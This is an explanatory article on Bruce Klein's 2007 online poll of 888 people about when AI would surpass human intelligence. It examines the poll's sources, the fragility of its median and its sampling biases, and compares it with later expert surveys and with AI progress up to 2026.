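# Bruce Klein's 2007 online poll on when AI will surpass human intelligence

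## Who ran the 2007 poll, whom did it reach, and how do we know about it?

In August 2007 Bruce Klein, then at a small AI company called Novamente, asked one question online: "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?" He got 888 responses, and about half gave a date before 2050. People who collect forecasts about AI still list the poll, probably because of its size. AI Impacts, a research project that studies when AI might match people, knew of twelve such surveys when it compiled *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). The next-highest number of participants in its table, after Klein's, is 72.

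Much less survives about how Klein ran the poll and who answered it.

### Klein and the AGI community of 2007

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks people can, rather than one narrow task such as playing chess or filtering spam. Few researchers used the term in 2007. Ben Goertzel, who founded Novamente and had co-edited a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*, reckoned in a talk published early that year that at least 50 people at a 2,000-person AI conference would now want to talk about general intelligence at the human level (Goertzel, 2007). He counted that as progress, because five years earlier the mainstream conferences had held no workshops or special sessions on the topic. He disliked the phrase "human level AI" because he thought it set the goal too low, and he found it hard to say what "human level" would mean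 for a mind quite unlike a human one. Klein's question used nearly the same phrase a few months later.

The AGI people overlapped with a second group, futurists who talked about the singularity, the point at which machines smarter than people would start to transform the world faster than anyone could follow. In May 2006 the two groups met at a workshop in North Bethesda, Maryland, which Goertzel thought was probably the first large-scale meeting between academic AI researchers and "radical futurists". *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Wang, 2007) contains the proceedings. The AI researchers included Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis and Sam Adams of IBM, and the futurists included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hugo de Garis. Goertzel was struck by how small the gap between the two groups was. One of the closing panels had the theme "What Are the Bottlenecks, and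 How Soon to AGI?", so Klein's circle was already discussing his question more than a year before he ran the poll.

In *Seminal Singularity and AGI events*, LaBlogga (2006) called both the workshop and the first Singularity Summit, held at Stanford a week earlier, seminal. But LaBlogga complained that people in these movements worked almost entirely alone, had no common vocabulary (especially the singularity people) and preferred theory to action.

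Klein helped organise the workshop, which belonged to the Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. In the preface to *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel gave him "the lion's share of thanks" and wrote that the workshop would not have happened without him. A biographical footnote to Goertzel's talk, dated 8 February 2007, lists Klein as director of the institute and president of Novamente.

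Novamente was a small software company, known publicly for its virtual characters. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) says it was founded in 2001 and had twenty-odd people, with clients including Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. Reason (2007), covering that year's Singularity Summit a few weeks after the poll, described Goertzel's work at Novamente on AI avatars that would improve themselves.

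Klein worked in life extension before AI, or perhaps alongside it. Fight Aging!'s *A Conversation With Bruce J. Klein* describes him as chair of the Immortality Institute, a membership organisation that supports research on longer lives, though it's hard to date his time as chair precisely. When the post was written, he was months into a trip around the United States and had filmed more than a hundred hours of interviews for a documentary. The blogger was less interested in the film than in the contacts Klein was making with journalists, scientists, businessmen and community leaders. This network, which was not one of AI researchers, is the best available clue to how someone at a twenty-person company could get 888 answers to a question about AI.

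He also had a post at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced AI and hosted the Singularity Summits. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, write that he was with Novamente and the Singularity Institute at the time of the poll, but they don't name his post at the institute. He stayed with both organisations for at least another year. On 29 August 2008, Klein (2008) used his Novamente address to announce the institute's next summit to a mailing list, in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*. Modha (2008), who spoke at the summit, later named Klein in *Singularity Summit 2008* as one of the people who had organised and run it.

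Klein's last documented role is in the AGI conferences, which grew out of the 2006 workshop and have been held every year since 2008. The contact page for the 2011 conference lists him and Goertzel among the creators of the series.

### Who answered

AI Impacts says little about who the respondents were. Its page *Klein AGI Survey* (2014) attributes the 888 responses to "friends" but doesn't specify what kind. The quotation marks are on the original page, which suggests that the word came from an earlier text, perhaps Klein's own, but AI Impacts doesn't identify it. In its overview of all the surveys, AI Impacts describes Klein's participants as "not known", except that they were acquaintances of someone enthusiastic about AGI. The table there lists the participants as "Futurism?" and leaves the response rate blank.

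"Friends" is an odd word for 888 people, and it is unclear from the later accounts what it meant. In 2007 it could have meant contacts on a social network, subscribers to a mailing list, or anyone Klein felt he could email.

Most of the respondents can't have been AGI researchers, because there weren't enough of them. Five years later, after the field had grown, the two AGI conferences that met together in Oxford in December 2012 drew 111 participants by Müller and Bostrom's count. Klein's poll had eight times as many responses. The respondents could have been other kinds of AI researchers, but nothing in Klein's career suggests that he could reach hundreds of them, and Goertzel's estimate of 50 in 2,000 suggests that few of them would have cared about the question. The typical respondent probably followed the subject without working on it. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post from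 an online group that read Bostrom's book on the subject, similarly guesses that many participants in these surveys were not AI experts, and singles out Klein's poll and two others.

The first published description of the poll makes the sample sound more expert than the evidence supports. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, introduced the poll as one of two earlier studies of "expert opinion" on AGI. They later described the people in those two studies and in their own as "interested, informed individuals". "Interested" is safe, since Klein's respondents chose to answer, and "informed" is plausible for many of them, but nothing in the article supports "expert".

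None of these accounts gives the respondents' occupations or countries, or the number of people who saw the question and ignored it, so nobody can calculate a response rate. They also leave unclear whether Klein restricted the poll to people he had contacted or opened it to anyone with the link, and whether the form stopped people from answering twice. The 2010 article reports 888 responses, but if some people answered more than once, the number of respondents was smaller by an amount that nobody can now estimate.

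For comparison, Müller and Bostrom designed their own survey of AI experts, run in 2012 and 2013, so that they could answer these questions. They emailed unique links to people in four defined groups, and the web form accepted submissions only through those links. They could therefore report that 170 of 549 people (31%) had replied and that answers from uninvited people were extremely unlikely. They made an exception for one group, a Greek professional association, which they could reach only through its mailing list.

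Klein may have taken similar care and written it down somewhere. Sparse records are normal for early polls on this subject. The AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists around 1972, and almost all that survives besides the results is one sentence about his method. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College polled the attendees but never published the results, which Müller and Bostrom had to request from them years later. Müller and Bostrom also list the response rate as unknown for the AGI-09 survey, in which Goertzel and his co-authors questioned 21 attendees of the 2009 AGI conference.

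### How the record survives

The original source is a web page that Klein put up. Müller and Bostrom cite it in a footnote, giving the address of a copy that the Internet Archive made on 26 February 2011. Judging by the address, the page was on Novamente's website, in a section under Klein's first name. Müller and Bostrom describe it as containing "a few numerical results and interesting comments", and quote its description of the poll as being about "when we may see greater–than–human level AI".

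The address of the comments looks like that of a single blog post, so they may be remarks that readers left under the post or explanations that respondents sent with their answers. The archived copy did not open in December 2026. Unless someone recovers it, we can't read the comments or anything Klein wrote there about how he found his respondents.

There may have been a second page. AI Impacts calls Klein's site "AGI-world", which doesn't match the Novamente address, and its table links to two original documents for the poll but only one for most of the other surveys. Klein could have posted the question in one place and the results in another, which would explain why the two descriptions of the source differ, but this is speculation.

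The earliest known account with both the question and the figure of 888 is the article by Goertzel and colleagues, published in the futurist magazine *h+* on 5 February 2010, two and a half years after the poll. The article is about their own AGI-09 survey and has two sentences on Klein's poll near the end. They call Klein a "futurist entrepreneur" but don't mention how he recruited people, or that he and Goertzel had run a company together.

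The same three authors then wrote up their survey in an academic journal article, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011). The article includes a figure of Klein's results, which later readers have mostly had to rely on. AI Impacts places the figure on page 4, but the journal article runs from page 185 to page 195, so the reference must be to the preprint.

In April 2011, Anders Sandberg of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, posting as Anders3 (2011), mentioned the poll briefly in *When will we get our robot overlords?* He had just finished a survey with Bostrom at a conference on machine intelligence, and wrote that their results fitted with two earlier studies, one of which was Klein's poll, cited by title. He said that the new survey was small and its participants had selected themselves, so it didn't "prove anything in particular", and he suspected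 that the people who answer such surveys tend to think alike.

Müller and Bostrom supply the month, August 2007, and Klein's two affiliations. They evidently didn't rate the poll very highly, since they leave it out of their list of four notable earlier surveys and mention it only in a footnote, as a "further, more informal" one.

The easiest account to find is the AI Impacts page dated 29 December 2014 and last updated in December 2020. It is the source of the word "friends", and it takes its chart of the results from the 2011 paper. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* wrongly lists the poll under 2011, most likely because the paper with the figure appeared that year.

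Several of these accounts depend on each other. AI Impacts got its chart from Baum and the two Goertzels, and Ben Goertzel worked closely with Klein. He was chief executive of Novamente, where Klein was president, and the two had started the AGI conferences together. He was also director of research at the Singularity Institute, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*. His ties to Klein make his account more trustworthy in one way, since he could ask Klein for the numbers. But the numbers were also useful to him. The 2010 article cites the poll to support its conclusion that it was no longer a fringe belief that human-level AGI was "just around the corner", and he had built a company on that belief.

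There is no sign that anyone misreported the poll. The closest thing to an outside check is Müller and Bostrom's footnote, which cites Klein's own page rather than Goertzel's articles. The footnote confirms that the poll took place and when, but it doesn't give the number of responses.

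## What did the 888 respondents answer, and can the answers be scored in 2026?

The full breakdown of the answers appears only in Baum and colleagues' chart, but the written accounts give three results. AI Impacts reports that roughly 50% of respondents gave a date before 2050. The median answer was between 2030 and 2050. Goertzel and colleagues write that "the bulk" of respondents expected human-level AI within the next half century.

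At least one of the ranges probably covered twenty years rather than a decade, because the median was given as "2030 to 2050." If Klein had offered the 2030s and the 2040s as separate choices, the median would have fallen in one of them.

The earliest known statement of the median is in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011), a report on the conference survey that Sandberg had blogged about. Sandberg and Bostrom looked at Klein's post on 24 January 2011, so they may have taken the median from there and not from the chart. Their reference dates the post to 5 August 2007 and gives the site's name as "AGI-World" alongside the Novamente address. AGI-World was therefore probably Klein's name for his Novamente blog, so there is less reason to suspect a second page. If the post contained the results from the start, either 888 answers came in during the first five days of August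 or the poll had opened earlier. Klein may also have posted the question on the 5th and added the results later.

### Why the median is fragile

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from earliest to latest. When the answers are ranges of years, you find the range that contains the median by adding up the shares, starting with the earliest range, until the total reaches 50%. You can estimate a year within that range by assuming that the answers are spread evenly across it, but they may not be.

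People who answer "never" can go at the far end of the line, because "never" is later than any date, but people who decline to predict have no place in it. Leaving those who decline in the total in effect counts them as answering "never".

This matters a lot when the running total is close to 50% at the edge of a range, as it seems to have been in Klein's poll. The table shows the effect with invented numbers, not Klein's results.

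| Invented answer | Share of everyone | Share of those who predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 20% | 22% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 28% | 31% |
| After 2050, or never | 42% | 47% |
| Declined to predict | 10% | left out |

Among all respondents, 48% chose a date before 2050, so the median falls in the open-ended group after 2050. Excluding the 10% who declined raises that share to 53% and moves the median before 2050. It would be about 2048 if the answers in the middle range were spread evenly.

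None of the written accounts mentions whether Klein's form had a "never" option or a way to decline, or how anyone treated such answers. So we can't tell whether "roughly 50%" and "2030 to 2050" are based on the same total. If they are, the median must be close to 2050, and a reader who takes the midpoint of the range, 2040, as the median is off by most of a decade. If they aren't, the median could be much earlier. For example, if a quarter of the respondents had declined, 50% of everyone would be 67% of those who predicted, and the median would be well inside the range or even before it.

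More careful surveys involve the same choice. Müller and Bostrom asked their experts for the year by which they were 90% confident that machines could do most human jobs, and 28 of the 170 ticked "never". The averages leave those 28 out. If "never" were counted as later than any year, the median would be the answer about 60% of the way through the other 142, ordered from earliest to latest, which is presumably later than the 2075 they reported. But they printed the number of "never" answers next to their averages, so a reader can make a rough correction.

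### Where the reports disagree

"The bulk" is hard to reconcile with "roughly 50%". Half a century from August 2007 ends in 2057, seven years after AI Impacts' cut-off. Perhaps many respondents chose a range that began in 2050, and Goertzel and colleagues counted them too. They may instead have excluded everyone who gave no date, which would raise the share, or used "the bulk" loosely.

Klein asked when AI would *surpass* human-level intelligence, but the article reports when people thought human-level AI would be *achieved*. Anyone who expects AI to surpass the human level by some date must also expect it to reach that level by then, so the share who expected human-level AI within fifty years is at least as high as the share who expected AI to surpass that level within fifty years. But we can't use the article to determine when respondents expected AI to surpass human intelligence.

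The survey list at AI Impacts is inconsistent about the median of Klein's poll. Its summary mentions three surveys that asked for a prediction without probabilities, and puts the median of two of them "in the 2050s" and of the third in 2085. The third is easy to identify as a different survey, so Klein's poll must be one of the first two. But the table further down the same page gives Klein's median as 2030 to 2050. The mismatch was already there in the January 2015 version and remained after the January 2024 update.

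The poll at the 2006 Dartmouth conference, the other survey said to point to the 2050s, doesn't support that date either. In the table that Müller and Bostrom published, 23 of 123 people thought that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 50 years, 50 said it would take more than 50 years, and 50 said never. The median answer is therefore "more than 50 years", which means any time after 2056. My best explanation for both errors is that someone reduced each range to the edge nearest the 2050s, which was the upper edge for Klein and the lower edge for Dartmouth.

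The table is the better guide to Klein's poll, since Sandberg and Bostrom give the same range, as does *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. The agreement is weak confirmation, because all of these figures could have come from one chart.

### What one date leaves out

Even a perfect record of the 888 answers wouldn't show what people meant by them. AI Impacts points out that nobody knows how people interpret being asked when something will happen, and suggests that they may give the year by which they think there's a 50% chance it will have happened. They could also give the most likely year, or a year by which they're fairly sure it will have happened.

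The years people give for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance can be far apart. In the Müller and Bostrom survey, the medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Someone with those beliefs could honestly have chosen an answer before 2030, between 2030 and 2050, or after 2050 in Klein's poll, depending on which probability they had in mind. The poll's results also don't distinguish someone who was nearly certain of 2040 from someone who had no idea and picked the middle. The poll is not known to have asked people to set aside wars and other catastrophes, as some later surveys did, so a late answer could have come from someone who was quite optimistic about AI but expected a catastrophe to delay it.

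The wording is also ambiguous, because "surpass" could mean exceeding people slightly or by a wide margin. Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought that many years might separate the two. They gave a median chance of only 10% that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching the human level, and 75% that it would happen within thirty. Two of Klein's respondents who agreed completely about the future of AI could therefore have given answers decades apart.

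"Human-level" is no easier to define, since it might refer to an average person, the best person in each field, or everyone working together. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase because they found it elusive and thought it put some people off answering. They asked instead about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, but one expert still objected that they couldn't say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" as well.

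Brian Wang, who blogs about future technology, noticed the problem at the time. In a post on 13 August 2007 answering Klein's question, he wrote that people were reading it in many ways. He gave separate dates for the hardware, for AI at roughly the human level and for AI far superior to people, which is a better answer than the poll could record. Anyone else who had three dates in mind had to choose one, and the totals don't show which.

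The experts in the AGI-09 survey disagreed about the order of the milestones as well as the dates. Goertzel and colleagues asked them about passing the Turing test (holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a person), solving problems like a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and becoming superhuman. The experts did agree that superhuman AI would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. But one of them thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine taking the test would have to hide how clever it was. If that's right, AI could be well past people in science while still failing at something most people find easy, which would make it hard to name the year in which it "surpassed human-level intelligence".

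### Scoring the answers in December 2026

The reported median implies that one range began in 2030, so one or more earlier ranges covered the years before that. The range that contains 2026 has about three years left. If Klein split the early years further, say at 2020, any range that ended before 2026 has closed. The 2030 to 2050 range and the later ones haven't begun.

If AI has not yet surpassed human-level intelligence, the respondents who chose a range that has already ended were wrong, and the other answers cannot be scored yet. If AI surpassed it in 2026, those who chose the range that includes 2026 were right, and those who chose a later range predicted too late a date. That last group includes whoever gave the median answer and many of the "half before 2050", who chose 2030 to 2050.

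The case that AI has surpassed human intelligence is strongest in mathematics, where it has proved conjectures that the best human specialists had failed to prove for decades. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which is about which calculations are out of reach for any efficient method.

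The first argument that AI has not yet surpassed human intelligence is that language models often fail when controlling a robot. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot and reported that the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. But Klein may not have counted controlling a robot as part of intelligence, and most of the AGI-09 experts thought that AGI probably wouldn't need robotics.

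The same model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, are harder to dismiss. People could solve all the environments when the test came out, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Whether Astra has caught up with people on this test depends on how much help it is allowed. It scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to results Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

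Even the significance of AI's results in mathematics is open to argument. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but added that solving problems is only a stand-in for the real goal of understanding.

The same facts therefore give different verdicts on different readings of Klein's question:

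| What "surpass human-level intelligence" means | Has it happened by December 2026? | Which answers were right? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the best people at one hard intellectual task | Yes, but chess computers did so in 1997 | None, since it came before the poll |
| Do research that the best specialists couldn't | Yes, at least in mathematics | The range containing 2026 |
| Do virtually all mental work better than people | Disputed | Undecided |
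| Do everything better than people, including physical work | No | Undecided, apart from closed ranges, which were wrong |

The first reading is too weak to be what Klein meant, because it would have made his question pointless in 2007. The other three are reasonable, but we already know the results, so a scorer could pick the second to favor the early answers or the fourth to count against them.

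To avoid this problem, a question has to define its terms in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from a panel that was given a definition of AGI. Under that definition, AI must be able to handle at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in primarily non-physical occupations, at a running cost of no more than five times that of the equivalent human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when a majority of the panel agrees that it has, so the forecasts can eventually be checked. The robot result would be irrelevant under this definition, and the proofs would count for little unless AI could do the rest of the work at an acceptable price. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it did, expected this to happen in 2050.

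Scoring the poll as a whole, as a forecast of a 50% chance that AI will surpass human intelligence before 2050, doesn't solve the problem. The usual method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 50% forecast gets 0.25 either way, the same as a coin toss. Treating the poll as a forecast is also a stretch, because the share of people who name a date isn't a probability.

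## How did the choice of respondents shape the result?

The poll is less precise than its 888 respondents make it look. If Klein had drawn 888 people at random from a defined population, the share who chose a date before 2050 would have had a margin of error of about 3.3 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 888)). About 95% of such samples land within that distance of the true share, so a result of 50% would have meant a true share between 47% and 53%.

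Klein's respondents were a convenience sample, made up of people he could easily reach who chose to answer. The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, not for who heard about the poll or who chose to reply. Collecting more answers would not correct for either.

### How unequal response moves a result

Here is an example with invented numbers. Klein's question reaches 10,000 people, and 30% of them expect AI to surpass human intelligence before 2050. If 15% of that group reply but only 5% of the others do, the poll gets 450 replies from people who expect AI before 2050 and 350 from everyone else. The first group is then 56% of respondents, though it is only 30% of the people reached. Reaching 100,000 people instead would make the margin of error much smaller, but the poll would still show 56% instead of 30%.

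You can also work backwards from the 50% in Klein's poll to the early camp's share of the people he reached. If the early camp was *k* times as likely to answer as the late camp, that share was 1/(*k* + 1), which is a third for *k* = 2 and a quarter for *k* = 3. If the late camp was twice as likely to answer, the early share was two thirds.

Nobody knows *k* for this poll. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers gives some idea of how much response rates can vary between groups. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey says that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. These gaps are well short of a factor of three, but they compare demographic groups, and the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Opinions about AI probably had more effect on who responded to Klein's poll, which asked about nothing else. Even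 *k* = 1.5 would put the true share at 40%, which differs from 50% by three times the margin of error.

### Which way each bias probably pushed

Klein appears to have recruited through a network of AGI, singularity and life-extension enthusiasts. AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect people who work on AGI to be biased toward early dates. The most optimistic people are the most likely to think the work is worth doing, and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. But it also notes that AGI researchers work on the problems closest to human-level AI, so they may know the most about it.

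Most of Klein's respondents can't have been AGI researchers. Enthusiasts who follow AGI are also self-selected for optimism, but they don't have a researcher's knowledge to make up for it.

There is little good evidence that people who hope to live for centuries predict earlier dates for AI because they want it to arrive in time to help them. In a collection of public predictions about AI, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the number of years they thought AI would take.

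People's interest in the topic also affected who answered, which probably shifted the result in the same direction as recruitment did. Klein's question assumes that AI will surpass people, and anyone who finds the idea silly has little reason to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, calling it biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom had tried to avoid terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "singularity" that would tie their survey to a particular camp, although its title did include "Artificial Intelligence".

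They also emailed 28 non-respondents, picked at random from two of their groups, to press them for an answer, and three replied. Two gave dates earlier than their group's median and one gave a later date, so the check didn't support the worry that non-respondents expect AI later. But three answers are very few, and the views of the 25 who still didn't reply would be the most useful to know.

Shared reading and mutual influence don't inherently favor earlier or later dates, but they reduce the effective sample size. When people who follow the same blogs give similar answers, the poll contains fewer than 888 independent opinions. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between their answers. With made-up values of 20 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.2, Klein's 888 answers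 are equivalent to about 185 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 7 percentage points. If the same famous forecast had shaped everyone's answers, the median would mostly reflect that forecast.

Repeat votes, if the form allowed them, probably came from enthusiasts, but only a large number would have changed the result much. If 50 of the 888 answers were second votes for a date before 2050, removing them would lower the share for those dates from 50% to 47%.

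### Groups that answered the same question

The best test of these guesses is a survey that asked several kinds of people the same question, because the wording can't explain differences in their answers. Müller and Bostrom's survey did this, as did one by the AI researcher Toby Walsh. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) summarises Walsh's survey. Both surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which Müller and Bostrom defined as a machine that could do most human jobs.

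| Survey | Group | Answers | Median year for a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Müller and Bostrom | Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2050 |
| Müller and Bostrom | The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |
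| Walsh | Two groups of AI and robotics experts | 200 and 101 | 2061 and 2065 |
| Walsh | Online readers of an article about a poker-playing AI | 548 | 2039 |

Walsh's online readers are the closest match to Klein's respondents because they were a large group of mostly non-experts who found a question online and chose to answer it. Their median forecast is more than twenty years earlier than the experts' and falls within the 2030 to 2050 range of Klein's poll.

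The gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey is smaller, eight to ten years. Many critics of AI hype attended their philosophy conference (Dreyfus had been a keynote speaker), but the median there was still 2048. Interest also affected who replied, with responses from 65% of the AGI conference-goers and 29% of the most-cited authors. As a result, the AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers and strongly influenced the combined median of 2040, which is earlier than any other group's median.

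Gruetzemacher and his co-authors ran a third comparison in 2018. They approached randomly chosen attendees at two mainstream AI conferences and a joint conference on human-level AI, and got 164 complete responses. The joint conference that year included the annual AGI conference, which Klein had helped to create. Its attendees gave earlier dates than the other attendees and were more certain of them, even after adjusting for job, region and gender.

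Assuming it used natural logarithms, their regression implies that the human-level AI crowd expected to wait about half as long as the others for a single system able to do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for. If the same ratio held for Klein's poll, a median 23 to 43 years away would correspond to 46 to 86 years among mainstream AI researchers, or roughly 2053 to 2093. This is only a rough guide, since Klein polled a different crowd in a different decade. People at the same conference also disagreed a lot, and the whole model explained only about 16% of the variation in those forecasts.

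Klein's respondents probably expected AI to surpass human intelligence earlier than experts did, perhaps by decades, but they may not have expected it earlier than the general public. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* found that Americans put a 54% likelihood on machines beating the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years, a less cautious forecast than Klein's respondents gave.

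### Surveys that asked different questions

The other surveys are harder to compare with Klein's, because each asked about something slightly different.

| Survey | Respondents | What it asked about | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 contributors to reports on converging technologies | Being able to build machines equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 votes at the Dartmouth conference | Machines simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
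| Klein, 2007 | 888 online responses | AI surpassing human-level intelligence | Median 2030 to 2050 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | 50% chance by 2040 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 35 attendees of a conference on machine intelligence | Human-level machine intelligence | 50% chance by 2050 |

The AGI-09 and Oxford surveys, whose respondents came from Klein's circle or near it, give dates close to those in his poll. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* calls the AGI-09 participants experts but "probably highly selected" for optimism. The two surveys that recruited people in other ways give much later dates. Bainbridge's respondents mostly worked outside AI, so working outside the field isn't enough to make someone predict an early date. This fits the idea that interest in AGI leads people to predict earlier dates, though 26 people are too few to confirm it.

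The AI@50 conference, held a year before Klein's poll, looks like the strongest evidence that his sample was unusual. Only 19% of voters there expected machines to simulate "every aspect of human intelligence" within 50 years. But the wording mattered a lot. On another question, about when we would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to simulate human thought on a machine, 44 of 89 voters (49%) chose an answer within 50 years. Understanding something well enough to build it isn't the same as building it, and fewer people voted on this question, but the audience still looks far less sceptical here. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a very demanding standard, and someone who thinks machines will never have feelings could answer "never" while expecting them to beat people at every job.

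Later surveys found even larger effects of wording. The 2023 survey of AI authors asked some people about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines there as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about the "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Although the two milestones seem similar, their median dates were more than 69 years apart, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. That is larger than any gap between groups in the first table, so wording alone could explain a difference of 20 or 30 years between Klein's poll and a survey that asked a different question.

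### Do the surveys agree?

Goertzel and colleagues wrote that the results of AGI-09, AI@50 and Klein's poll broadly "concur", because significant numbers of people in all three thought human-level AI was likely by around mid-century. This overstates the optimism at AI@50, where few voters expected success within 50 years.

In *A summary of AI surveys*, Katja Grace (2015) noted that almost all the surveys that asked for probabilities put a 50% chance of human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. She thought this agreement was "probably mostly evidence that people talk to each other" and hear the same famous predictions. But she also counted it as some evidence of accuracy, because if the surveys had disagreed wildly, most of them would have to be wrong.

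Agreement between surveys is strong evidence only if their samples are independent, and these weren't. Müller and Bostrom say that the Oxford group overlapped significantly with AGI-09, and two of their own four groups came from conferences that they had organised or hosted. Sandberg, posting as Anders3, suspected that people who answer such surveys think alike, and the results he posted fit that suspicion. The philosophers, AI people and other academics at his Oxford conference gave much the same answers, so the similarity probably came from whatever had brought them to the conference.

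A copying error makes the agreement look even closer. AI Impacts lists 2040 as the median for the 100 most-cited authors, but that is Müller and Bostrom's median for all four groups combined. Their table gives 2050 for the most-cited authors, so the estimate from the group with the least connection to AGI appears ten years closer to the AGI crowd's than it was.

The earlier surveys agreed with each other, but a 2016 survey of a much broader group gave a later date. Its 352 respondents, who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, gave a median estimate of 45 years until high-level machine intelligence, or about 2061. The survey used a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's, which may account for part of the difference. But you would also expect this difference if the earlier surveys had mostly sampled one community.

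### The comparison today

The 2023 survey, from the same series, did far more than Klein to limit self-selection. The organisers wrote individually to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, kept the topic vague, paid respondents and sent reminders. They got 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. Some people still declined to take part because of their opinions, and a tiny informal poll mentioned in the *FAQ* suggested that this might explain about 10% of non-response.

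The median for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, close to Klein's "about half before 2050", but this does not confirm his sample's forecast. The median had been 2060 in the previous year's survey, so the experts moved towards a date that Klein's respondents had given when it was much further away. Müller and Bostrom also warn that AI predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made, and in 2023 the year 2047 was 24 years away.

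The newest comparable survey is from the Forecasting Research Institute, which questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on other forecasting questions, gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. If the 20% chance that it doesn't is included, a rough interpolation from the experts' other answers puts a 50% chance of AGI in the late 2050s. By that estimate, Klein's respondents still gave slightly earlier dates than experts did nineteen years later.

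### Bias and error

These comparisons show how the opinions of Klein's respondents differed from other people's, but not whether they were right. Suppose that a representative sample of AI researchers in 2007 would have had a median of 2065, and that the median in Klein's poll was 2045. The poll's median would then be 20 years earlier than the researchers'. If AI surpasses human intelligence in 2045, the poll's median would still be exactly right. If it happens in 2030, the poll's median would be 15 years too late and the researchers' 35 years too late. The researchers' median would be closer only if it happens after 2055.

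Recent forecasts suggest that experts often expect AI advances later than they happen. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the public did worse. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on a recent set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

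People who select themselves can also forecast well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says the combined forecasts from its 2025 online survey were about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the people closest to the technology as too optimistic but "among the most right about recent progress".

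None of this improves Klein's sample, because forecasting benchmarks correctly a year ahead is quite different from dating human-level AI decades ahead, and most of his respondents weren't the people closest to the technology. But it does mean that a tendency to predict early dates is a poor reason to push the poll's date later. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as next year. If it does, Klein's median will have been too late, even though his respondents were probably more optimistic than the experts of their day.
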